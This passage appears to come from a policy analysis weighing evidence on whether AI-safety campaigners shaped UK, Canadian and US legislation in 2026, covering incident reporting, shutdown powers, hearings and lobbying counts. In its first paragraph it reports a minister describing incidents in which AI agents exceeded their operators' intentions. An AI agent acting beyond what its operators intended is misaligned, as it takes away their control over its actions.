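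The government's amendment resembles earlier requests from campaigners. PauseAI UK had proposed a way of reporting new kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack to the AI Security Institute, and NC12 would have required incident reports after a shutdown. But in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the minister described a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents had exceeded their operators' intentions, and presented the government's action as a response to these and to rapidly improving models.

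Process tracing can narrow this down. If officials had drafted the amendment before the summer, the incidents could have sped it up but not inspired it. If drafting began afterwards, minutes of the minister's promised meeting with Sobel and Ward might show whether the MPs suggested incident reporting. Peers also kept the idea of a shutdown power under discussion, and were calling for an AI "kill switch" by early September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Researchers could easily ask whether any of them had met ControlAI.

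On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the country needed a new conversation about AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by the MP who questioned him, shows Burnham quoting a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that companies are using AI to build their next models. This is direct evidence that official advice reached him. It doesn't rule out that campaigners influenced him too, because a prime minister may prefer to cite his own experts in public, whoever persuaded him.

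Burnham had also promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the September letter had asked him to use the presidency to seek an international agreement. The letter can't have caused the promise if he first made it before 11 September, and it is one of several possible causes if he made it later. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go, so campaigners may also have helped one side of an existing argument.

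Industry lobbying pushes in the other direction. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI mostly targets backbench MPs and peers, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Given the industry pressure, a campaign could have a real effect without changing policy, by preventing ministers from weakening it, but this would be very hard to detect.

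### Canada and the United States

ControlAI claims that its work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, two of his colleagues, and leaders of FLI and MIRI. Their presence is good evidence that campaigners influenced what the committee heard, but weaker evidence that they caused the hearings. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists who warn about AI, work in Canada and might have prompted hearings without the campaigners. Committee records could show who proposed the hearings and whether ControlAI's one Canadian staff member had already briefed them.

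The American figures are large, but they mostly measure activity. ControlAI counts more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and over 195,000 messages from constituents. lgonza and a co-author give a more useful breakdown for roughly the first nine months, when ControlAI briefed staff in over 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress in person. A junior aide may never pass a briefing on to the member, but briefing the aide who drafts AI bills could matter a great deal.

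The strongest candidate for a campaign effect in the United States is the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, which they announced five days before Sobel introduced his. The timing could reflect campaigners working in both countries, or lawmakers reacting to the same models and summer incidents. The case for influence would be much stronger if ControlAI had briefed both American offices before they began drafting and the bill used ControlAI's definition of superintelligence.

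Elections, rather than campaigns, could also explain lawmakers' positions on AI. American lawmakers were preparing for the November 2026 midterms when Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and polls showed that many voters were worried about AI. Some lawmakers may have supported restrictions to win votes, while others may have stayed silent for fear that AI companies and investors would fund their opponents. Comparing members seeking re-election with senators who were not would roughly indicate how much these pressures mattered.
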